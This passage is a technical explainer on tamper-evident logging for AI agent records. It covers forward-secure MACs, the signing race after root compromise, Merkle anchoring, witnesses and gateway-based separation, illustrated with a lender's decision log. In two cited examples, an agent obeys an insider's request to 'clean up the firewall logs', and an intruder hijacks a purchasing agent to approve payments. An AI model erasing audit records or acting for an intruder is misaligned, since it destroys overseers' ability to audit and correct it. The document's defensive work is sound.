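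Hoang and colleagues prefer to leave the intruder no older tag to present. Their system, QuickLog2, computes a MAC for each entry, m_i = MAC(k_i, e_i), but stores only a single running tag T for the whole log. It combines the MACs by exclusive or, written ⊕, an operation on bits that cancels itself out when applied twice. After four entries:

T = m1 ⊕ m2 ⊕ m3 ⊕ m4

To remove e4 from the end of the log, the intruder needs m1 ⊕ m2 ⊕ m3, which equals T ⊕ m4. Computing m4 requires k4, which the server has erased. The intruder also can't reorder the entries undetected, because each entry has its own key. But if a single entry changes, the auditor learns only that something in the log is wrong. The auditor could then no longer rely on the applicant's refusal, even if the intruder had changed only an entry from an hour earlier.

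### The gap before signing

A tag protects an entry only after the tag is created, and on an ordinary Linux machine there is a delay before that happens. When a program opens a file or starts another program, the kernel, the core of the operating system, places a log message in a queue. Separate software later takes the message out, signs it and stores it. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder who acts quickly enough can gain root access, meaning full administrator rights, and remove the messages about the break-in from the queue before the software signs them. The log still passes its cryptographic checks because those messages never reached it.

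Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, measured how quickly an attacker can shut down a logger and how long messages wait before the logger writes them. They took the three fastest of 15 recent exploits that give an ordinary user root access, and these shut down the logger in 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds. Two widely used loggers, auditd and sysdig, left messages unwritten for between one and ten seconds under heavy load. A newer logger, eAudit, took about a tenth of a second when the machine was busy, but around ten seconds on average when it was nearly idle, because messages stayed in the memory of idle processor cores.

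Signing each message inside the kernel as the event happens, before the message enters the queue, fixes this. Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which does this and erases each key right after use, so the keys that signed the evidence are gone by the time the intruder has root access.

Researchers disagree about how much this slows down a server. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports an overhead of 8% to 11% for programs that generate many log messages. Mishra and Sekar found that KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made programs run six to ten times slower on one processor core, and slower still on eight. They reproduced overheads of around 10% with the lighter workloads from the original papers. For example, the QuickLog2 test of a popular database produced about 4,000 events a second, while Mishra and Sekar's test aimed for 300,000 a second per core. The low figures therefore seem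 accurate for a quiet server but greatly understate the slowdown on a busy one.

Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, signs messages in the kernel and sends them to another machine, typically within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds. The total overhead was 15%. The signatures still matter because network connections fail and because a future exploit may be faster than the three they timed.

The lender's decision log is easier to protect than its system log. The recording software can sign entry 15,600 before the agent sends the letter, and at one entry a second nobody will notice the delay. The race to sign entries before an intruder can alter them matters for the system log, which would show how an attachment that arrived at 13:59:00 gave somebody control of the server at 14:00:00.

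### Nitro and a definition of success

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logging system that addresses both truncation and the race, and defines exactly what Nitro protects. Such definitions are useful because small changes to a design can undo its guarantees. For example, Hoang and colleagues found that KennyLoggings departed from Bellare and Yee's design in a way that invalidated the security proof it relied on, although they think a new proof could replace it.

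Zhao and colleagues assume an intruder who starts without root access and gains it through an attack that the system logs. They assume the time between the logged events and root access is too short to sign the log entries from a queue but long enough to sign them immediately. Before gaining root access, the intruder cannot read secrets in the kernel's memory. They also assume that the server and the auditor share a secret at the start, and that nobody can recover a value once the server overwrites it.

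They define security as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a series of log messages, M1 to Mq. A real intruder has less control than this, so the game errs on the side of caution.
2. The game picks a random starting key and a random secret state, and signs the messages in order.
3. The attacker receives what a root intruder would find after message q: the current key and state, the running tag, and encrypted copies of the earlier tags.
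4. The attacker submits a log of r messages and a final tag.

The attacker wins if the auditor accepts the tag and the log lacks any of the original q messages or has changed them. Adding messages after Mq does not count as a win, which builds Schneier and Kelsey's boundary into the definition. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning:

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins the game]

Zhao and colleagues say a system has forward authenticity if this probability is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power. KennyLoggings does not meet this definition. It stores every tag unencrypted, so an attacker can submit the first few messages with the matching old tag and win every time, which gives an advantage of 1.

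Nitro uses a running tag like QuickLog2's, but occasionally saves an encrypted copy. From its secret state S, the server derives three values with a keyed function F whose output looks random to anyone without the key:

- the next state, F(S, 0)
- the next signing key, F(S, 1)
- a mask, F(S, 2)

The server stores the running tag T_i in masked form, as X_i = T_i ⊕ mask. It then overwrites the old state, so an intruder cannot recompute the mask or recover T_i. The auditor can recompute the mask from the starting secret and use it to recover T_i.

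In the lender's example, suppose the server saves X2 just after the refusal, and the intruder later alters e3. The final tag no longer matches, but X2 does, so the auditor knows e1 and e2 are intact. With QuickLog2, the same change would have left the auditor unsure about all four entries.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's advantage. Written out in full, it is:

Adv(A) ≤ Adv_F + Adv_G + 1/2^τ

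Adv_F and Adv_G are the chances of telling the function F and the MAC G apart from truly random functions, and τ is the length of the tag in bits. If both functions are sound, the attacker can do little better than guess the tag. Nitro uses 64-bit tags, so a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The limit on the attacker's chance of success grows with the number of processor cores, since each has its own key and tag, and with the number of entries if the auditor needs to identify the intact ones. Multiplying by 36 cores and the lender's 18,000 entries still leaves the chance of a correct guess below one in 20 trillion.

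### Speed and lost messages

Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with earlier systems on a 36-core virtual machine, repeating each test 30 times. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on everyday software such as a web browser. In a separate comparison on Intel hardware, Nitro's overhead averaged less than a tenth of NoDrop's. NoDrop uses special processor features to prevent changes to the log, and it loses no messages.

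The stress tests also showed how much log data each system dropped because it could not keep up.

| Stress test | QuickLog2 | eAudit plus Nitro's cryptography | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Web server | 95.2% | 34.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Repeated reading and writing | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

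QuickLog2 would have detected an intruder's change to the mail server's log, but 94% of that log was missing before any tampering. Plain eAudit lost little but has no tags. Adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit raised its losses on the mail server from 1.9% to 35.7%, so the cryptography alone does not explain Nitro's low losses. Zhao and colleagues attribute those mainly to how Nitro times its transfers out of memory, and its speed mainly to the separate key for each core, which lets the cores sign in parallel.

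Losing a message can also break the check on the messages that survive. Mishra and Sekar point out that one dropped message in KennyLoggings or QuickLog2 makes the verifier use the wrong key for every later message. Nitro's running tag would have a similar problem if a message disappeared after signing, since the auditor cannot recompute the tag without the missing message.

WinSeal numbers its messages and uses each number to choose the key, so if some messages are lost, the rest still verify. But the operator has to decide whether a gap came from an overload or an attack, and an intruder without root access may be able to cause an overload on purpose.

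Zhao and colleagues also replayed two known attacks 20 times each, one of them with the log cut off at a random point. Nitro detected every change and correctly identified the intact messages. It saved an encrypted tag after every message in this test, but in normal use it saves them only occasionally, so an auditor could verify entries only up to the last tag saved before the change. A faster variant, Nitro-R, discards repeated messages before signing them, but Zhao and colleagues advise financial platforms to use the ordinary version.

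The lender's decision log gets one entry a second, which is far below these limits. The limits matter more for an agent that runs commands, because a single command can produce thousands of system events, and those events may be the best evidence of what the agent did.

### Old keys that survive

Every scheme described here depends on erasing old keys, but a snapshot of a virtual machine can preserve them. Suppose the lender's server is a virtual machine, and an administrator takes a snapshot of it, including its memory, at 13:00. The snapshot contains the key for entry 14,401. An intruder who finds it can compute all the later keys and re-sign the 3,600 entries from the hour before the break-in, including the refusal, and the verifier would accept them.

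Entries from before 13:00 remain protected. The oldest key the intruder can obtain therefore sets the boundary, which can be earlier than t_c but no later. An investigator who wants to rely on the tags should ask for a list of snapshots as well as an estimate of t_c.

Restoring a snapshot can make the server reuse keys even without an intruder. If the server crashes at 13:30 and the administrator restores the copy from 13:00, the server will sign new entries with keys it already used between 13:00 and 13:30. WinSeal's method of computing tags is secure only if each key signs one message, and Mishra and Sekar warn that methods of this type are especially vulnerable when keys repeat. The server should start a new log with a new k0 after any restoration.

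Starting again from a new random key limits the damage from a stolen one. By default, WinSeal does this after every batch of 65,536 messages, so a key in an old snapshot becomes useless a batch or two later. At the lender's pace, one batch would last about 18 hours, so the lender would need far smaller batches. WinSeal also stops changing to new keys while the network is down, because it has to deliver each one to the remote server first. Leaving memory out of snapshots is simpler, provided the software never writes the key to disk.

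Copies of a key can also remain in a program's memory after use, and Mishra and Sekar describe three ways this happens. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may remove the command that erases the key because the program never reads that memory again. The operating system may move a page of memory and leave the old contents behind. The program may also put a temporary copy somewhere the programmer did not intend. Mishra and Sekar used a special erasing function to prevent the compiler problem. They consider the other two unlikely to help an intruder but could not rule them out.

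Ordinary application code carries a greater risk. Many agent frameworks use Python, where giving a variable a new value usually leaves the old bytes in memory until something else overwrites them. A developer at the lender could implement k_(i+1) = H(k_i) correctly and still leave many old keys for an intruder to find. The lender couldn't detect this problem from the log, but it can check for it in advance by running the software with a known k0, computing the keys that should have been erased, and searching a copy of the software's memory for them.

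A key can also leak before the break-in. KennyLoggings saves time by computing 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 megabytes. These are future keys, so they do not endanger old entries. But an intruder without root access might infer one through a side channel, such as tiny differences in how long memory reads take. They could then forge everything signed with that key or a later one, including the entries about their own break-in. QuickLog2 and Nitro expose less secret data, since QuickLog2 keeps 48 bytes for the whole system and Nitro keeps 48 bytes for each core.

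### An intruder who was there first

Suppose the intruder took control at 08:30, half an hour before the agent's first decision. They see k0 when the server generates it, or when it arrives if the verifier chooses it and sends it over, and can then compute every key for the rest of the day. The log contains no entries from before t_c, so forward integrity holds but has no entries to protect. In Nitro's game, q is zero and the attacker has no messages to alter.

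Mishra and Sekar exclude this case by assuming that no attacker has root access when logging begins or for a few seconds afterwards. The assumption must hold again after every restart, when the server begins a new log with a new k0. An intruder whose software survives the restart gets the new key.

An auditor cannot tell from the tags whether the assumption held. If every tag from 09:00 to 14:00 is valid, either nobody changed those entries or somebody had the keys from the start. To tell which, the auditor needs evidence of what was running on the server at 09:00, from a source other than the server's own log.

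## External anchoring: committing to the record outside the intruder's reach

Forward integrity does not protect the log if someone copied the old keys before the lender erased them, or protect the applicant if the lender kept them. An external anchor can close both gaps. It is a hash or Merkle root of the log, stored where an intruder on the lender's server cannot change it, such as with an auditor, in a public log or on a blockchain. At 13:20:00 the lender could compute a root over its first 15,600 entries and send the 64-character result to one of these places. To rewrite the refusal later without being detected, someone would have to produce the same root from different entries.

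An anchor can also record the length of the log, so that nobody can cut off the end unnoticed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening the work of AI agents that write genomes, has the verifier keep an outside copy of both the latest hash and the number of entries. Tallam tested chains with and without a separately attested latest hash by deleting one record at a random position in each of 2,000 trials. A hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions, missing only those at the end of the log, while a chain with the attested hash exposed all of them. A real intruder would target the end rather than a random position, because the traces of the break-in are there.

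Designers of agent logs often leave anchoring to the operator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, supplies its latest hash on request so the operator can anchor it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a framework for AI agents that probe networks for weaknesses, lists a separate test in which an attacker rebuilds the whole chain. A system can pass this test only with anchoring switched on.

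### Four premises

The case for trusting an anchored entry rests on four premises:

1. The lender published the root before t_c.
2. Nobody can find different entries that give the same root.
3. The verifier gets the root from somewhere the intruder does not control.
4. The entries still exist, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.

If all four hold, an entry that matches the root is the one the lender had when it published the root.

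Investigators may estimate t_c wrongly, but an anchor's date comes from outside the server. If they move t_c back an hour, they can discard the roots from that hour and still rely on the earlier ones. The date also limits backdating. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes an internet standard for logs that stay private while signed roots leave the firm. An entry in such a log can carry any internal time, but it must have been created by the date of the first anchor that covers it. If an approval dated 13:30 first appears under a root from 14:10, the anchor proves only that the approval existed by 14:10.

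The hash function may also fail one day. SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress by how many steps they can break. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports two inputs with the same hash after 31 steps, and work published in 2026 reached 35 steps in practice and 37 in theory. In these attacks, the attacker chooses both inputs, which would help an applicant who prepares two versions of a form and swaps them later. An intruder who arrives at 14:00 has a harder task, because the lender has already fixed one input.

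AI makes the pace of such attacks harder to predict. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* reports that an Anthropic model broke a shortened version of the cipher LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer, though it made only limited progress on SHA-1, an older hash function. The lender can prepare by anchoring again, which means hashing its stored entries and old roots with a newer function and publishing the result. It has to do this before SHA-256 fails, because afterwards it could not prove that it was hashing the original entries.

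A verifier who takes the root from the lender's own website may be checking the intruder's log against the intruder's root, and the two will match. The verifier has to get the root from the place where the lender anchored it and know which of the roots published there belong to the lender. Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator announce its blockchain address separately, for example in a signed document. An intruder who replaces that document can send the verifier to a false series of roots, unless the verifier noted the address before the breach.

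Finally, the intruder can wipe the disk. Parties that received only 32-byte roots cannot help restore the log, because nobody can reconstruct 15,600 entries from a root. The lender could prove that a log had existed, but not what was in it. A copy on another machine would preserve the whole log, and the person affected by a decision can keep a copy of that entry. Sigstore runs a public log of software signatures, and its announcement *Rekor v2 GA* advises users to store the proof they get on upload beside the item it belongs to. If the lender had sent the applicant her entry and its proof with the refusal letter, she could still prove the refusal after the lender had lost all its records.

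### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Earlier, the applicant recomputed a root from e2, H(e1) and "right". That was an inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is under one particular root. As the log grows, the lender publishes new roots, and a consistency proof shows that the newer log contains all of the older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the lender published one root after e3 and another after e4:

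- left = H(H(e1), H(e2))
- old root = H(left, H(e3))
- new root = H(left, H(H(e3), H(e4)))

The consistency proof is "left", H(e3) and H(e4). The verifier combines "left" with H(e3) and compares the result with the old root, then combines all three and compares the result with the new root. Both roots come from the same value of "left", which covers the refusal e2, so nobody changed the refusal between them. The verifier does not need to see any entries.

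*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies these proofs for public logs of website certificates, the kind DigiNotar issued. A proof for a log of 18,000 entries takes at most 16 hashes. The design also adds a 0 byte before each entry and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes when hashing them. Without these different prefixes, someone could present the pair H(e1), H(e2) as a single log entry, because its hash would be "left".

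### Equivocation and witnesses

A consistency proof compares a log only with its own past, so it does not expose equivocation. The lender could show the applicant a log in which e2 is a refusal and show the regulator one in which e2 is an approval. Both would receive valid proofs every day, because each version is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

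The two readers can expose the lender by comparing roots. If they hold different roots for the same number of entries, both signed with the lender's key, somebody with that key signed two histories. If their roots cover different numbers of entries, they can ask the lender for a consistency proof linking the two roots, which it cannot supply. The comparison does not reveal which history is true.

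Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, shows a related limit using Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. When browsers pass on only the roots they have seen, a trusted monitor can catch an equivocating log but cannot determine whether a certificate issuer also did something wrong, because it never receives the certificate. A dishonest log can also raise a false alarm over a harmless certificate. Chrome sends a monitor at Google a random sample of certificates from users who have agreed to this, and a monitor that receives certificates can judge both the log and the issuer. For the same reason, the applicant and the regulator should exchange her entry along with their roots.

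If people check each item with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n false items is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula that Treitz applies to Chrome's sampling. If one applicant in a hundred checks her entry against an independent root, a lender that deceives 300 applicants has about a 95% chance of being caught, while one that deceives a single applicant has a 1% chance.

Readers must be in contact with each other to compare roots. *VCT* (2026), a system for keeping transcripts of conversations with language models, compares roots across one user's devices. *Fortress* (2026) proposes replacing a trusted noticeboard with people's existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app. Loan applicants don't know each other, so the lender would need witnesses to compare the roots.

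A witness signs a log's new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root it signed for that log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can show that a log has only grown, but detecting two conflicting histories takes several. If a verifier requires signatures from at least 10 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting roots need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. If it requires only seven, two separate groups of honest witnesses could each sign a different history.

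The same article reports that custodians hold 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitnesses. One team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so they are less independent than 15 devices from separate teams would be. Mih does not count a witness that the log's own operator runs. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that, at a given time, the signed root belonged to the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen. Witnesses do not check whether the entries are true.

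### Where to publish the root

The lender has four main options. The table adapts a comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues and adds witnesses.

| Place | Whom the verifier must trust | Who can verify | Cost | If the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest held by another party | The holder and the signing key | Anyone with the digest and public key | Negligible | The anchor survives if someone else has a copy |
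| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and key | Anyone who accepts its certificate | Low | Old timestamps remain useful if someone kept them |
| Transparency log with witnesses | The log operator, or enough of the witnesses | Anyone with the proof | Low | Old roots survive with the witnesses and other copies |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Anyone with the entry and proof | Medium | No single operator holds the anchor, but an outage delays new ones |

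A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time and returns the result. It doesn't have to keep a copy, so the lender should store its timestamps somewhere other than the server. If an intruder deletes them, neither the intruder nor the lender can get replacements with the old dates.

Transparency logs depend on people continuing to run them. IPng Networks, a small operator, retired a log because of a software bug, according to its *Certificate Transparency* page. TrustFabric warns on transparency.dev that its test witnesses may disappear or be reset without notice. Sigstore intended to make a new version of its log the default but will keep the old version for the foreseeable future, according to its *Rekor Evolution*. A lender that keeps records for five years can reduce this risk by using more than one log. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent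 Digital Supply Chains*, a specification from the main internet standards body, lets firms register the same statement with several services and submit only a hash of sensitive content.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute haven't already agreed whom to trust. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for a firm and its regular auditor. They did not test these alternatives against their own system. A regulated lender probably doesn't need a blockchain, because its regulator can name an acceptable anchor. Two companies in different countries whose agents deal with each other have more reason to use one.

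### The Agent Flight Recorder

The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the Agent Flight Recorder, is a Python prototype of about 1,500 lines plus a 30-line program on the blockchain. It links entries in a hash chain, groups them into batches and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. From the Merkle root M_t of batch t, it computes the value it publishes:

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

The sign || means the two values are joined end to end. Batch 0 has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes take the place of the earlier root. With 100 entries to a batch, the applicant's refusal is the last entry in batch 155, and R_155 commits the lender to that batch and all the earlier ones. If someone deletes batch 120, the published R_121 was computed from a root that none of the remaining batches can produce.

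The researchers tested the recorder on a simulated workload of an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, about 15% of them at the same time as others. They added one layer of protection at a time and ran each test 30 times on one Apple computer.

| Configuration | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
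| Plus hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| Plus Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Plus anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per entry. Compared with the plain log, it adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, though Bindschaedler and colleagues describe all 48 microseconds as added time. Every hundredth entry takes far longer, 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then builds the tree and signs the message to the blockchain. That time doesn't include sending the message, which a real system would send in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 events from a real coding agent and found the same pattern with shorter times.

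The cost depends on gas, the unit of computing work that users of the Ethereum blockchain pay for. Over 100 transactions on a test network, an anchor used 91,800 gas on average. The price of gas is quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, the calculation is:

- 100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 anchors
- 1,000 × 91,800 = 91.8 million gas
- 91.8 million × 0.01 gwei = 918,000 gwei, or 0.000918 ether
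- 0.000918 × $2,500 = $2.295, or about $2.30

The researchers measured the gas but assumed both prices. The 0.01 gwei price is for a layer-2 network, which processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. The calculation omits the separate fee these networks charge for posting data to Ethereum. On Ethereum itself, at an assumed 30 gwei, the same anchors would cost $6,885. If the lender operated 24 hours a day, it would pay about $2 a day on the cheaper network and almost $6,000 a day on Ethereum.

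To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The configurations without a hash chain detected none of the attacks.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log into two histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

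The chain's 90% means it caught nine changes out of ten and missed the one to the last entry. The Merkle tree caught that one too, because the changed entry no longer matched the hash stored when the batch closed. This assumes the intruder leaves the stored hash alone, but an intruder who controls the server can replace it, rebuild the tree and recompute every later root. If the lender kept all the chain and tree hashes on that server, neither method would then detect any changes, but the anchored roots would still expose them.

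The 100% in the anchoring column confirms that the software works as designed, but it is not an estimate of how many real break-ins an anchor would expose. The test log filled exactly 100 batches, so no entries were still waiting for an anchor, whereas a real intruder will usually find some. In the fork test, the researchers compared a second history with the published roots of the first, and any difference in the entries was bound to change the root. The researchers also note that detecting a log cut short after a takeover requires copies on another machine.

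### The exposure window

Suppose the lender anchors every 100 entries and, unlike in the main example, the intruder takes over at 11:45:50, just after entry 9,950. The last published root covers entries 1 to 9,900, which leaves 50 entries exposed. The intruder can rewrite those 50, add 50 invented ones and publish a root for the complete batch. All 100 entries will then match an anchor. An investigator therefore has to check both that the entries match an anchor and that the anchor was published before t_c.

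If publication is instant, the worst moment for a takeover is just after entry 9,999, when 99 entries are exposed. Just after entry 10,000, none are. If all moments are equally likely, the average is 49.5. In practice, publication takes time, and at one decision per second each second of delay exposes one more entry. For a delay of d seconds:

- average exposure = 49.5 + d entries
- worst case = 99 + d entries

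With a delay of 12 seconds, for example, the average is 61.5 entries and the worst case is 111. The lender can shrink this window by paying for smaller batches. At the same assumed prices, batches of 10 would lower the average to 4.5 entries plus the delay and cost $22.95 per 100,000 entries. Batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents but expose 499.5 entries on average, more than eight minutes of decisions.

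The average understates the damage because the exposed entries are always the latest ones, and those are the most likely to show how the intruder got in. In the main example, the intruder takes over at 14:00:00, just as entry 18,000 completes a batch. If publishing the root takes even a few seconds, entries 17,901 to 18,000 are exposed, including entry 17,940 with the malicious attachment. Evolving keys would still protect these entries from changes.

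The lender can also vary the interval by risk. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings and only at the end of a mission in a low-risk simulator. The lender could anchor every loan of €25,000 or more immediately and batch the rest.

### Blocked anchors and stolen credentials

An intruder can widen the window before taking over the server. If they block its connection to the anchoring service at 13:30 and take over at 14:00, 1,800 entries have no anchor. An ordinary outage has the same effect, because an agent using the Flight Recorder keeps working while the blockchain is unavailable. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, but users can bypass the operator by submitting an anchor through Ethereum itself. A dishonest lender could also delay a root to gain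 time for editing.

Mih's remedy is to have the log's operator declare a maximum interval between roots. If a root is late, every witness can see that something is wrong, but not whether an attack or a fault caused it. The lender could then alert its staff after five minutes and stop the agent from paying out loans after 15, but this would let anyone who can block the connection halt its lending.

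Once the intruder controls the server, they can probably use its credentials to publish roots for false entries, but they cannot replace R_155, which the lender published before the takeover. In Mih's design, a witness compares each new root with the last one it accepted and must treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. A service that only adds timestamps would accept both roots despite the mismatch.

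Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the first root published on the blockchain for each batch number and treat a later, conflicting one as evidence of misbehaviour. This rule could backfire if someone steals the credentials before taking over the server. Suppose a thief gets them from a developer's laptop at noon and immediately publishes a false root for batch 155. When the lender publishes the real root at 13:20, it comes second, so the genuine refusal looks like a forgery. The lender can guard against this by rejecting batch numbers that arrive out of order and by regularly checking what is published under its name.

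After a breach, the lender needs new credentials. In Mih's design, the operator announces a new key in an entry signed with the old one, but a thief who has the old key can also announce a new key this way. The lender should therefore confirm its new key by another route, such as a letter to its regulator.

### Guessable hashes

A hash hides data only if the data are hard to guess. If an entry contains only "refused" or "approved", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a name and a date barely helps against someone who knows them. The applicant's inclusion proof contains H(e1), the hash of the previous applicant's entry. If she knows who that was and can narrow down the other fields, she can try combinations until one matches. The claim by Bindschaedler and colleagues that checking a record without its payload reveals nothing about the content therefore holds only if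 the payload is hard to guess.

The root of a large batch is much safer to publish. Even if the only unknown in each of 100 entries is a yes or a no, there are 2^100 combinations to try. A lender that anchors every large loan separately loses this protection, because each root then depends on one entry and an earlier root that is already public.

The remedy is to use H(r, e) as the entry's hash, where r is a random value, for example 32 bytes long. The lender stores r with the entry and reveals it only to people who may read that entry. Anyone else would have to guess r as well, which is not feasible. The lender cannot later pick a different r that makes the same hash fit "approved", because that would require a collision. Each entry needs its own r, since anyone who learned a shared one could again guess the entries that use it. The lender must back up each r, because without it nobody can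 connect the entry to the root.

Random values also let operators delete personal data properly. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old records but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. Someone could still recover easily guessed contents from a hash, unless the hash included a random value that the operator also deleted.

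## Separation: keeping the recorder apart from the system it records

An external anchor doesn't restore lost entries or make entries written after t_c reliable. The lender needs a recorder outside the agent's server to address both problems. It should store complete entries and, ideally, observe the agent's actions directly. The recorder is useful only if the intruder cannot get into it the same way they got into the server.

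### The separation test

Separation means that no single stolen credential, failed machine or dishonest administrator could damage both the decision system and its record. To test for this, the lender can draw up two lists. List D names everything that could damage the decision system on its own. List R names everything that could, on its own, alter or delete stored entries or stop new ones. The lender passes if no item is on both lists:

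D ∩ R = ∅

So far the lender fails, because root access to its only server is on both lists. Suppose it buys a second server, and the first immediately sends it a copy of each entry. The lender would still have a complete log if a disk failed, but one administrator manages both machines with the same login. At 14:00 the intruder takes over the first server and finds that login in its memory, left over from maintenance that morning. By 14:06 they have logged in to the second server and deleted entry 17,940 from both copies. Separate passwords would not help much if the company's sign-in service could reset them both.

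A system can also fail the test without a break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An insider with no special privileges asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent complies because its permissions allow both actions, so its account belongs on both lists.

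The lender can move its recorder further away in six steps.

| Level | Where the recorder runs | What it now survives | What could still damage both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | In a separate program on the same server | A crash of the agent's program | Root access to the server |
| Host | On another machine | Failure of the agent's server | A shared administrator login |
| Account | In a cloud account with its own logins | Theft of a login to the agent's account | A person who administers both accounts |
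| Administrator | In an account that other staff manage | One dishonest or deceived employee | The lender's management |
| Organisation | At another company | A lender that wants to change its own record | A court or government with power over both companies |
| Jurisdiction | At a company in another country | An order from one country's authorities | A flaw in software that both companies use |

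A higher level of separation does not make up for a failure at a lower one. Storing records at a foreign company does not protect them if the lender's server holds a password that can delete everything there. DigiNotar's certificate servers each kept their own logs, so they rank no higher than the first row. In the Drift thefts, the event logs were probably beyond the reach of the stolen token.

How much separation is needed depends on who might want to change the record. Separation at the administrator level is probably enough against an outside intruder. The applicant is in dispute with the lender itself, so she needs a recorder at another organisation. The last level matters mostly to companies in different countries whose agents deal with each other. For a consumer lender, storing applicants' incomes abroad may create more legal trouble than it prevents.

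### Keeping stored entries out of reach

The simplest design gives the agent's server an append-only permission, a credential that can add entries to the store but not change or delete them. In many storage systems, however, permission to write a file includes permission to replace an existing file of the same name, so an intruder could overwrite entry 15,600 by adding a new file with its name. The store therefore has to reject names that already exist or keep every earlier version. If the person who controls the permission also manages the agent's server, the lender has the same problem as with the shared login.

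Nobody can change an entry once it is on write-once storage. NIST, the US standards agency, includes a control for this kind of storage in its 2020 catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). NIST counts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once, but not media with a write-protection switch, which someone can turn off. At 512 bytes an entry, a 4.7-gigabyte DVD would hold about 106 days of the lender's decisions. NIST adds that the control does not cover records before they reach the audit trail, so an intruder can still change an entry that is waiting to be written to the disc. Anyone with physical access to the disc can also destroy it.

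Cloud providers sell a software version, a lock that prevents deletion until a set date. The lender should find out who can lift the lock early and what happens to locked entries if someone closes the account. A lock also stops the lender from erasing personal data when the law requires it, unless each entry has its own encryption key that the lender can destroy.

In both designs the server sends entries out. The lender can instead have a collector log in to the server with a separate account, read the new entries and copy them to the store. The server then holds no password for the store. The intruder can still change entries that haven't been collected, up to about 10 if the collector comes every 10 seconds, but entry 17,940, a minute old at the takeover, is already safe in the store. The collector's account should only be able to read from the server, because otherwise a thief who stole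 it could damage both the server and the store.

One-way transfer uses hardware that lets data move in only one direction. In a typical device, called a data diode, the server's side has only a light source and the store's side has only a light sensor, so data can reach the store but nothing can travel back. The intruder can't log in to the store over that link, whatever passwords they have. But the store can't confirm what it received, so the server has to send entries more than once in case some get lost. Because the link can't send records back, somebody has to visit the store to read them.

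All of these designs protect entries that have already left the server, but after 14:00 the server can still send false entries or stop sending entries altogether.

### Recording at the gateway

To get reliable entries after t_c, the lender has to move observation as well as storage off the agent's machine. It can use a gateway, a separate machine through which the agent must make every call to the model and to outside tools. When the agent needs a credit file, it sends the request to the gateway, which records the request, adds the password that the bureau requires, forwards the request and records the reply. The agent has no passwords of its own for the bureau, the letter service or the loan database.

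The compromised server left the €20,000 payment out of its log. The payment instruction now has to pass through a gateway that the intruder does not control, which records it whatever the server does. The intruder also cannot make the gateway record a payment that nobody requested.

Intruders can still request real payments that look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI agents gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions ran under a trusted identity. A gateway would record the same payments accurately, but its record would not by itself show that anything was wrong.

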